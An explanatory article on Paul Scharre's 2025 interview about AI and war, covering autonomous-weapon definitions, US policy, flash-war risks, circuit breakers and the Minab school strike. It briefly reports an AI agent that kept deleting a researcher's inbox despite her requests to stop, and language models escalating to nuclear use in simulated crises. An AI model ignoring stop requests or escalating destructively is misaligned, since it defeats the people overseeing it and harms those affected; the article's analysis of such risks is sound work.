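# Paul Scharre on how AI could transform war: the 80,000 Hours interview of 2025

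## The interview, its guest and what counts as an autonomous weapon

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who works on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. In an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Luisa Rodriguez asked him how AI could change war. They recorded the interview on 23 and 24 October 2025, and 80,000 Hours published it on 17 December 2025. It lasts about two and three quarter hours and covers drones, nuclear command, cyberattacks, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the rules that states might agree on.

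Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan. He then worked at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. When the Pentagon revised that policy a decade later, Scharre (2023) explained the new text in *NOTEWORTHY* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he is now executive vice president. He has written two books, *Army of None*, about autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds*, about what nations compete over in AI. When he discusses the directive, he is partly describing his own work, so he knows what its drafters meant to permit but also has some reason to think well of it.

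Scharre thinks that competition between militaries rewards speed, and that this may push combat beyond human control over several decades. He doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, because militaries can choose how they use the technology. He also thinks AI could make war more precise and spare civilians, but overall he says he doesn't "feel great about it all". Above all, he wants people to keep control over escalation and nuclear weapons. He considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and would rather pursue narrow limits that major powers might accept.

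Autonomous weapons concern Scharre, but he says "that's not really the scary stuff". He is more afraid of AI tools that help someone design a biological weapon, and of cyberattacks on power grids, water treatment plants and other networked systems. Both worry him because capable models spread quickly and may put extreme violence within reach of small groups. He thinks the worst of these catastrophes are probably unlikely, but says he would rather not find out.

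The programme's introduction is more alarming than Scharre is in the interview. In the introduction, Rodriguez writes that "we are hurtling toward" a battlefield singularity, a tipping point at which combat outpaces human decision. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) repeats "hurtling", but the summary below the introduction uses "inching", and Scharre estimates in the interview that getting there "might take several decades". The introduction also attributes a "use it or lose it" dynamic to him, a phrase he never uses in the conversation.

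### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Rodriguez puts nearly this wording to Scharre. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's similar definition of a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

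Scharre sums up an autonomous weapon as one that makes its own decisions "about who to kill". Taken literally, that is too narrow, because it leaves out weapons that attack radars, ships or incoming missiles, which he also calls autonomous later in the interview. The longer definition is therefore the better one to use when assessing his claims.

A separate set of terms describes the person's role. A human is *in* the loop if a person must approve each attack, *on* the loop if a person supervises and can stop the weapon, and *out of* the loop if nobody can intervene in time. The two sets of terms only partly overlap. A weapon that waits for approval before each attack is not autonomous, but one with a human on the loop can be, because it keeps selecting and attacking targets unless the supervisor stops it. As events speed up, a human on the loop comes closer to being out of it, because a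 supervisor with only two seconds to press a stop button has little real control.

Scharre compares the development of autonomous weapons with that of self-driving cars. Carmakers have added one function at a time, such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, automatic braking and self-parking, though the end point, a car without a steering wheel, is easy to picture. He says militaries are automating in the same piecemeal way, which would mean there is no clear point at which war becomes autonomous. They are handing over tasks in finding targets, processing sensor data and presenting it to decision makers, as well as in the missiles and drones that carry out attacks.

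The comparison with cars has a limit that he does not spell out. Each new feature brings a car a little closer to driving itself, and no single one is decisive. In a weapon, picking the target matters far more than any other function. A drone that takes off, navigates and avoids obstacles by itself is still not an autonomous weapon if a person picks what it hits.

### "In the loop" and Directive 3000.09

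Senior American officers often talk of keeping humans in the loop, but Scharre says this is "not actually official US policy". He is right about weapons in general. Nuclear weapons are an exception, and he cites a policy of human control for them. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets a softer requirement, that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This does not require anyone to approve each attack, since a commander might exercise judgment simply by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

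Most of the directive's requirements are procedural. Developers must verify hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. People who authorise, direct or operate it must act with appropriate care and within the law of war, according to the Department of Defense's summary. Certain autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. The department can issue waivers, but a law recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires it to notify Congress of each one within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration.

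The phrase about appropriate levels of judgment dates from the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, which Scharre's group drafted. In the department's announcement of the 2023 revision, one official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense largely agreed, noting that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group, but without major new limits on development.

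Critics object to the same looseness that makes Scharre's remark correct. Human Rights Watch (2023) faulted the revision for leaving the wording on human judgment as ambiguous as before. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department. It does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, and no policy covers the US government as a whole.

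The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, ordering the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with yearly reviews after that, according to the timeline in Small Wars Journal (2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgment. The deadline passed in early September and no replacement appears to have come out, so the January 2023 wording is still the one to check Scharre against.

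### Five cases

Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what the machine chooses after the last human act. A remotely flown drone chooses nothing of consequence, because a pilot watches the video, steers and picks the target. Most drones at the front in Ukraine were remotely flown when Scharre spoke, and such drones are not autonomous weapons, however small, cheap or numerous they become.

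A drone that homes in on a target chosen by a person comes closer. The pilot marks a vehicle and the software flies the last stretch, which helps if jamming cuts the radio link. Because the software guides the attack but does not select the target, the weapon does not meet the definition, and the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. American bombs in Vietnam already worked this way, steering themselves onto bridges that people had picked out. It is less clear how specific the person's choice has to be. Many choices fall between "that tank", which is plainly a human selection, and "any tank in this valley", which is not.

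A warship's automatic missile defence meets the definition. Once the crew switch it to automatic mode, it detects incoming missiles and shoots them down. This mode exists because several missiles may arrive at once from different directions, and people are too slow to deal with them. The system's autonomy is narrow, since people set the time, the place and the kind of threat, and the machine picks only the individual missiles. Countries have had such defences since at least the 1980s. Scharre notes that they have seen little use in their automatic modes, and that the Patriot, a land-based system of the same family, was involved in a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

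The fourth case became public on 10 June 2026, when *New Scientist* published an interview by Matthew Sparkes with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. Kokhanovskyy described a single test about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) relates that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a preset area, where they entered what he called "Terminator mode". Nobody had a link to them or could see their video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed".

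People had therefore chosen the area, the time and the rule, which was to attack everything. The drones only had to detect objects and choose which to strike. If the account is true, these were autonomous weapons with humans out of the loop, though rather crude ones. The software did not need to tell a soldier from a farmer, because the people who sent the drones had already decided to attack both.

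The evidence for the deaths is thin. It comes from one man, who claims first-hand knowledge of the project although his present company took no part in it, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. No one watched the attack, but crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The date is also uncertain. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the fighting around Bakhmut in 2023 better than mid-2024, when the Russians were attacking Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, but two months later the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) used the more accurate "if confirmed".

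The evidence for the Russian case is stronger. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Molniya-type drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone, and experts believed these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage, so they could still read the code that told the drone what to look for.

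Here too, people had made many of the decisions in advance. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports, citing investigators who examined the remains, that people had written the list of things to look for and operators had directed the drone toward a particular place. But Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the investigators, after studying this drone and others, believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. If so, the weapon meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

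The investigators belong to one side of the war, and wreckage is better evidence of what a drone could do than of what it did on one flight. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall before reaching its target and exploded, and that the fragments killed three people nearby. On this account, the software had not selected the victims. A piloted drone can hit a wall too, so the strike is weaker evidence about machines choosing whom to kill than the headlines suggested.

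### How autonomous is it?

Cases like these lead Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, to reject the yes-or-no question of whether a weapon is autonomous. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, they argue that autonomy is a spectrum and that people should ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. That depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. They complain that some people now use "autonomous weapon" to mean a cruise missile that can work without GPS, while others mean a machine that decides for itself whom to kill and when. Negotiators in Geneva needed a decade to agree even on a way of characterising such weapons, and they still have no definition.

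The confusion has had practical consequences. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in "fully autonomous weapons" and in domestic mass surveillance. Horowitz and Kahn think the dispute was partly about the difference between the company's term and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need only an update.

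Horowitz and Kahn also separate weapons from decision-support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or proposes targets and leaves the decision to a person. Such software can greatly influence an attack without being a weapon. The targets it proposes may go to the pilot of a remotely flown drone or to the operator of an autonomous one.

Scharre's account already allows for most of this. His comparison with cars describes a spectrum in which autonomy arrives function by function, and when he worries about American and Chinese drones meeting at sea, he says they need only "some degree of autonomy" to cause an incident. But his short definition is a yes-or-no test. He can't simply drop it, because some of the limits he favours would forbid one kind of autonomous weapon and allow another, which requires drawing a line somewhere on the spectrum.

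Measuring autonomy may take more than one scale, since discretion has several parts that don't always increase together. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar had full permission to attack but almost no ability to discriminate. A warship's missile defence looks highly autonomous because a sailor has only seconds to intervene, yet it may shoot at so few kinds of thing that by that measure it is hardly autonomous at all.

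## War at speeds that humans cannot control

Scharre expects the kind of automation now used in warships' missile defences to spread. In the 80,000 Hours interview he imagines a front line several decades from now, with thousands of drones on each side, missiles in flight and AI systems picking out new targets as they move. People watch and sometimes change the general instructions, like a coach on the sideline, but they can't intervene in individual attacks. He calls the point at which large-scale war becomes like this a "battlefield singularity", a term he borrows from Chinese writers.

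Elsa Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report with a preface by Scharre, traced the idea to certain thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. They expected AI to speed up combat until the human mind could no longer keep pace. Machines would then do most of the fighting, while commanders kept ultimate authority "on the loop" without taking part in each decision. Scharre's wording is stronger ("completely out of the loop"), but his coach is close to what Kania describes, because he oversees the battle as a whole but has no part in any one attack.

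The singularity was speculation by some writers, not Chinese doctrine. Kania doubted that the PLA had a consensus on taking humans out of the loop. She described a military whose senior officers distrust subordinates and often bypass them to direct small units themselves. She thought such officers might welcome software as a way around their staff, or might refuse to delegate to it as well.

"Hyperwar" is a similar American idea. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the chief executive of an AI company, described it in vignettes in a 2017 magazine article, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017). The American Security Project quotes their definition of it as a conflict in which human decision making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Scharre credits them with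 more or less coining the word, but MeriTalk (2018) traces it back at least to the Second World War, when it meant war in several theatres at once. Scharre does not go as far as Allen and Husain, who wrote in a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute that AI would carry us "inexorably" toward hyperwar.

### One commander and ten thousand drones

Scharre thinks the dramatic change is in command and control, more than in the drones themselves. Command and control means the people, procedures and communications a military uses to make decisions and direct its forces. Armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions because no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. He points out that many team sports have between five and a dozen players on the field, and that a football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls would need a completely different organisation.

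Software might not need the hierarchy. Drones in a swarm coordinate and adapt together, unlike 10,000 drones that each look for a target independently. Scharre imagines swarms that attack from several directions at once and repair their own communications networks. With autonomy, one person could send out 100 drones and tell them where to go and what to do, rather than fly one. Pilots take time to train, while a copy of the software costs almost nothing, so militaries would have good reason to build far more drones. They would still have to manufacture, transport and maintain the drones.

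He says a swarm could coordinate "perfectly", which is too strong. Drones that cooperate have to communicate, and an enemy can jam them.

His point about hierarchy is also mainly about numbers, not speed. Generals with 10,000 soldiers have never chosen each shot. They delegate to officers, who delegate further. With a swarm, commanders would delegate to AI systems instead of people. Scharre notes that a human can make sense of an order to use force in self-defence but not start a war, and he doubts that an AI system would grasp the consequences in the same way. A military could therefore lose control of individual attacks through scale alone.

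### The pressure for speed

The argument that competition will push people out of the loop has three premises:

1. The side that decides faster has an advantage in a fight.
2. A military that takes people out of the loop becomes faster, and may gain from this even if its machines make worse decisions.
3. Its rivals must then automate as well, including those that would rather not.

Scharre takes the problem from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and their decisions were bad but faster. Scharre fears an "arms race in speed", as in high-frequency trading, where firms automated to keep up with each other. But Work asked a question, and the argument holds only if the United States would have to copy its competitors.

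General Dan Caine, America's top military officer, told a conference in September 2026 that the side that sees, understands, decides and acts first would have the advantage (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). This is plainly true of a ship under missile attack, but much less clear for a whole war. Scharre describes the fighting in Ukraine as attrition along a fairly static front, where much depends on which side will bear more suffering for longer. He thinks drones have helped to freeze the front, because neither side can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them.

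Physical limits also reduce the benefit of faster decisions. Cutting a decision from one minute to a millisecond gains little when the missile may then take 20 minutes to arrive. Scharre expects an exchange of missiles to last several hours, perhaps ten. Even a very fast ground invasion would take at least days, and perhaps a couple of weeks. Some of the largest time savings also don't require taking decisions away from people. Scharre says the US Army needs hours to turn a satellite image into targeting data for its artillery and might get this down to minutes, largely by automating work that people now do by hand.

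Whether fast but bad decisions are an advantage depends on how much damage the mistakes do. If they lead a military to switch off its own system, the system's speed no longer gives it any advantage. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre recalls that after the Patriot's second friendly-fire incident of 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. People were in the loop both times, so these weren't autonomous attacks, but the automation was part of why the operators didn't understand what their system was doing.

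**Must rivals follow?** Scharre thinks countries can choose whether to follow a rival, and that finding the best use for a new weapon usually matters more than having it first. He also expects human judgement to stay valuable in controlling escalation, perhaps even if AI becomes better at thinking. He says another country's decision to automate its nuclear launches would be no reason for the United States to do the same. Work's question is most pressing when waiting for a person means losing the engagement, as when dozens of missiles approach a ship. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* similarly limits the case for autonomy to a specific class of decisions in which speed is becoming the deciding factor, and excludes planning, intelligence analysis and most other defence work.

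The premises therefore support a growing area of machine combat better than they support a singularity. The strongest reason to expect more is that automation can lead to further automation. In the CNAS article, Scharre argues that massive swarms would overwhelm human defenders, who would then have to automate their defences. Attackers would then have to respond to those defences.

Slow adoption, which Scharre considers the biggest barrier, mainly affects when this happens. Officers have to imagine a new way of fighting, buy the equipment through a slow bureaucracy, and then experiment to learn what it is good for. Service identity also slows adoption. The US Air Force cares about pilots, so the people who fly its Reaper drones wear flight suits in a mock cockpit on the ground. The Army calls its drone crews operators and adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier, using basically the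 same technology from the same manufacturer. Habits like these can delay automation for years, but a military that is losing a war may drop them quickly.

### The timetable

Scharre thinks isolated uses of autonomous weapons are likely over the next five to ten years (by about 2030 to 2035), but that their large-scale integration into operations is not. After 15 to 20 years, militaries might integrate them more widely and use small swarms to scout an area or strike targets that people have approved. He expects something approaching the battlefield singularity after 30 or 40 years, between about 2055 and 2065. Rodriguez afterwards restates this as 40 or 50 years, a decade longer than Scharre said.

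The first stage had apparently begun before Scharre gave the interview. If the account of the Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar is true, drones were choosing and killing targets by 2024. The Zaporizhzhia strike came less than nine months after the interview. These cases suggest that he placed the stage somewhat late, though they don't contradict him, because he gave a period in which such cases were likely rather than a starting date.

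Scharre was still right in 2026 that autonomous weapons had not become a large part of any military's operations. Caine's examples from Ukraine were piloted drones, some of which can keep flying toward a target when the radio link fails. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of them was plausible within the next few years. If she is right, wide use will come roughly a decade earlier than Scharre expected.

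The war probably explains much of the difference. Scharre says militaries never know what works until they fight, and Russia and Ukraine have been finding out every day while most armed forces plan in peacetime. His timetable may fit the Pentagon better than it fits Russia and Ukraine. Reaching his later stages would also take coordination as well as numbers, because thousands of drones that each hunt alone are not a swarm. In March 2026 he still expected the change to take decades.

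#### Cyberspace

Scharre makes a large exception for cyberspace, where he expects attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner because software can act there directly and nothing has to move physically. He says Russian cyberattacks have sometimes taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and that a conflict could unfold in minutes.

Scharre worries most about malicious software that can adapt to its defenders on its own. Software that copies itself and seizes computing power already existed when he spoke, but he thought AI models weren't yet good enough at software engineering to make it adapt this way. The models then improved quickly. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model because it was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence in June, found a real jump in the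 ability to exploit software flaws but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

This fits his prediction that cyberspace would change first, but the ability to hack doesn't mean a military has given up control. Governments also have to work out who is responsible for an attack before deciding whom to punish, and that may take much longer than the attack. In an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself.

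### From flash crash to flash war

Besides the speed of one side's machines, Scharre fears a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can stop them. The name comes from the stock market.

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in roughly 15 minutes, and leading indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. It began with one very large order to sell E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency algorithms then sold as well, according to the investigation summarised in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The joint report of the two US market regulators explains how the selling became a loop. A program was carrying out the large order at a rate tied to recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders passed the contracts rapidly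 back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept trading at wild prices for some minutes afterwards.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites later research concluding that high-frequency trading contributed to the crash, by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. The analogy therefore implies that fast systems can make a shock much worse even if they didn't start it.

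*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the general mechanism behind flash crashes as a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as part of its input. Such loops can also lead to military conflict, though a flash crash is distinctive for its speed. Militaries, like trading firms, keep their strategies secret, so nobody can test the two sides' systems together beforehand. Scharre says a weapon may do very well in tests, but its owners don't know how it will interact with the enemy's weapons.

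The differences make a flash war worse in some respects and less likely in others. All the E-mini traders used one exchange, which could stop them all at once, but two militaries have no shared exchange or referee to stop them. After the crash, the stock exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody could undo the sinking of a ship. On the other hand, a sell order crosses a market in a fraction of a second, while most weapons take longer to reach their targets. Machines could escalate at close to market speed only if the forces were already near each other or the conflict was in cyberspace.

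Scharre's examples are mostly slower than the name suggests. An autonomous boat or missile defence shoots something down in a crisis, the public is outraged, and leaders feel they must look strong. He mentions "Remember the Maine!", the American cry for revenge after a battleship blew up in Havana harbour in 1898. In such cases a machine causes the incident, but people escalate it over days or weeks and have time to stop, though they may not want to.

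#### What wargames show

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect a conventional crisis. Players signaled resolve by changing their systems' autonomous settings, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. A player who chooses a setting as a warning also becomes less able to hold back. The researchers also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

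The game is still weak evidence. RAND calls it exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. The weapons were imaginary, so the result depends on what people assumed about them. The game shows that flash war is a coherent possibility, but not how likely it is.

Newer studies mostly don't test how machines react to each other. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis games in 2023 as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. This design is better for measuring cause and effect, but the games measured how people handle uncertainty about machines.

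In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three language models against each other in 21 simulated crises. The models used at least one tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026). The models played in turns, so speed could not have driven the escalation. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, such games provide data about language models, not about nuclear crises. In September 2026 League and Dawson, also in War on the Rocks, called for controlled games repeated many times to "move beyond anecdote". Until someone runs such games with interacting automated forces, the case for flash war rests mostly on the analogy.

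Scharre concedes that there "aren't really historical examples of accidental wars", though there are many of miscalculation. He also doubts that a collision between drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. The historical record is good evidence about the slower path, since leaders have come through many dangerous incidents without going to war. It is weaker evidence about machines that respond to each other directly, because people made the decisions in nearly all of those incidents.

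### Timeouts and circuit breakers

Scharre seems to contradict himself about circuit breakers. Early in the interview he says markets have them to halt trading when prices move too violently, but war has no good equivalent and no way to "call timeout". Near the end he says he would like militaries to build human circuit breakers into their AI systems.

The exchange could pause trading for everyone in 2010, but no one has the authority to stop both sides in a war. A military can, however, limit its own systems. Scharre wants bounds on how badly things can go before "a human has to take some positive action" for them to continue. For example, a swarm might stop after a set number of attacks until an officer authorises more.

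A circuit breaker stops the machine unless someone acts, whereas a stop button works only if someone presses it in time. Scharre's CNAS article gives a small civilian example of why this matters, in which an AI agent rapidly deleted a Meta safety researcher's inbox and kept going despite her requests to stop. A limit of 20 deletions, enforced outside the agent, would have saved most of her mail.

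He also compares two cyberweapons there. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, spread beyond the Iranian centrifuges it targeted to computers in 150 countries, but its built-in safeguards prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards, escaped from Ukraine in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage. Stuxnet's safeguards show that one side can limit its own weapon without its enemy's agreement, although they were not strictly circuit breakers, because Stuxnet didn't need a person's permission to continue.

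This kind of limit can contain a malfunction and, at least in principle, interrupt a flash war, since a loop between two systems continues only if both keep responding. If one side's drones pause, the other side's have less to react to, and both governments get time to ask what happened.

A limit that pauses one side's systems can't make the enemy's systems pause. If the attack is real, the side that stops may lose ships or aircraft while an officer decides. Militaries will therefore be tempted to set the limit very high, or to switch it off in the crisis they built it for. An enemy who learns the limit might also use decoys to trigger it. Keeping the limit secret prevents this, but also means it can't reassure a rival.

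These drawbacks are smaller if the limit applies only to attack. A warship could still shoot down incoming missiles by itself, but a person would have to approve any strike on the launchers. The division isn't perfect, because a defensive system can start a crisis by shooting down an airliner or a manned aircraft. But it lets machines respond when seconds matter while people decide whether to widen the fight.

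## Human and machine judgement in targeting and nuclear decisions

Letting machines defend while people decide whether to attack makes sense only if people make that decision better than machines would. Scharre's rough test, which he gives in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that AI suits jobs with good data (or a way to create it), a clear measure of success, and a chance to try the system in the conditions it will work in. Self-driving cars pass this test because their makers can record a great deal of driving, add simulations and test on real roads, and everyone agrees that a crash is a failure.

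His military example is a drone trying to identify whether someone in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. A military can photograph both objects from many angles and in different light, then check the software's answers against the truth. Scharre expects AI to become better than people at telling them apart. It is much harder to tell whether the person with the rifle is an enemy. In some places civilians carry rifles against bandits, while a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. The answer depends on facts outside the picture, and often nobody learns afterwards whether the judgement was right.

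Even recognising a rifle is harder in war, because an enemy who knows what the software looks for can wrap rifles in cloth. Self-driving cars don't have to deal with people repainting the roads to fool them. The test also depends on whether people can know that a system works, so a model might be good at recognising combatants and still fail because nobody could show that it was.

Some of Scharre's caution comes from an experience in Afghanistan. He was on patrol with a small reconnaissance team when a man came toward them along a ridge. They couldn't tell whether he had a weapon or a radio, and they had previously met someone who herded goats as cover while reporting on the team. Scharre moved to a spot above the man, got his sniper rifle ready and listened to him talking in Pashto, which Scharre doesn't speak. Then the man began to sing. Scharre thought it would be bizarre for an enemy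 scout to do this, so he relaxed, watched a little longer and left.

The episode shows that a decisive clue can be something nobody would have thought to list in advance. It doesn't show that people usually read such clues correctly. Scharre left without confirming his guess, and a more frightened soldier might have fired before the singing started. Nor can it show what a machine would have done. Software that understood Pashto might have settled the matter sooner, and a drone can risk waiting because it has no life of its own to protect.

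### Precision and scale

Scharre thinks there is a "super strong argument" that AI could reduce suffering in war. People kill civilians through war crimes, through mistakes and because their weapons miss. In the Second World War, the US air force tried to hit individual factories in German cities, but its bombs were so inaccurate that they destroyed much else. Bombs guided by GPS or laser can now hit a chosen building, and some Americans came to expect drone strikes to kill no civilians at all. Scharre thinks AI could further reduce civilian deaths if militaries try to spare civilians, which they sometimes don't.

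Scharre is much less hopeful that machines will make war bloodless by replacing soldiers. The inventor of the Gatling gun, a forerunner of the machine gun, saw the carnage of the American Civil War and hoped the weapon would let armies send fewer men into battle. Machine guns instead helped cause the huge casualties of the First World War, although artillery killed more.

The two examples are compatible, because precision changes the harm done by each attack and automation can change the number of attacks. If AI halves the civilian deaths per strike but lets a military carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. The argument that precision reduces civilian deaths therefore depends on militaries not using the time and money they save to attack much more.

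It also depends on people noticing when the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Scharre gives the example of early Tesla drivers, who saw the car stay in its lane and concluded that it was a safe driver, as they would have with a person. Some of these cars then drove into concrete barriers or parked fire trucks. He also fears that people who approve attacks proposed by a machine will gradually stop feeling responsible for them.

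### Maven and the school in Minab

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested these arguments. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the military relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from Palantir, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The program lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

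US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, although many people worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared some targets beforehand. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

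On that first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The evidence that they were American is strong. Fragments and video point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the war is known to operate, and a preliminary US inquiry reportedly found American forces likely responsible, according to Just Security. Most of the dead were children by every count, but the total is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

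The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the compound, but a wall built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, and by 2026 the school had its own website, Air Force Times reports. American targeting data still listed the site as military. An analyst had noted changes there years earlier, but the note never reached the strike's planners, partly because their computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency".

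Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people working with outdated information. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this report, but its headline is much stronger than the finding. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November.

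These accounts disagree less than they seem to. Relying too much on a machine is a human failing, so people can be to blame even if Maven proposed the school as a target. It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven, since a planner with a paper list and the same out-of-date entry could have made the same mistake. Maven may have changed how much time anyone had to doubt the entry.

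According to CNN's sources, officials received alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that the intelligence was old. If so, they ignored the software's warnings, which suggests haste at least as much as automation bias (excessive trust in software).

Minab shows a limit to the precision argument. The missiles were accurate, but accuracy doesn't help when a military has chosen the wrong building. A person in the loop offers little protection either if that person sees only the outdated record. Scharre, by contrast, had one man to watch on the ridge and could wait for another clue.

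AI might even have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images and finding the new wall. This task is similar to telling a rifle from a rake, because people can label examples and check the answers. Semafor's military experts described such a comparison but did not know whether anyone had asked for one.

### False alarms and the always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president or another authorised person orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without authorisation. The always/never dilemma is that a safeguard for one requirement can weaken the other. For example, requiring one more person to approve a launch makes it harder for a rogue officer to start a war, but also adds a step at which a valid order could fail. An enemy who noticed such failures might take more risks.

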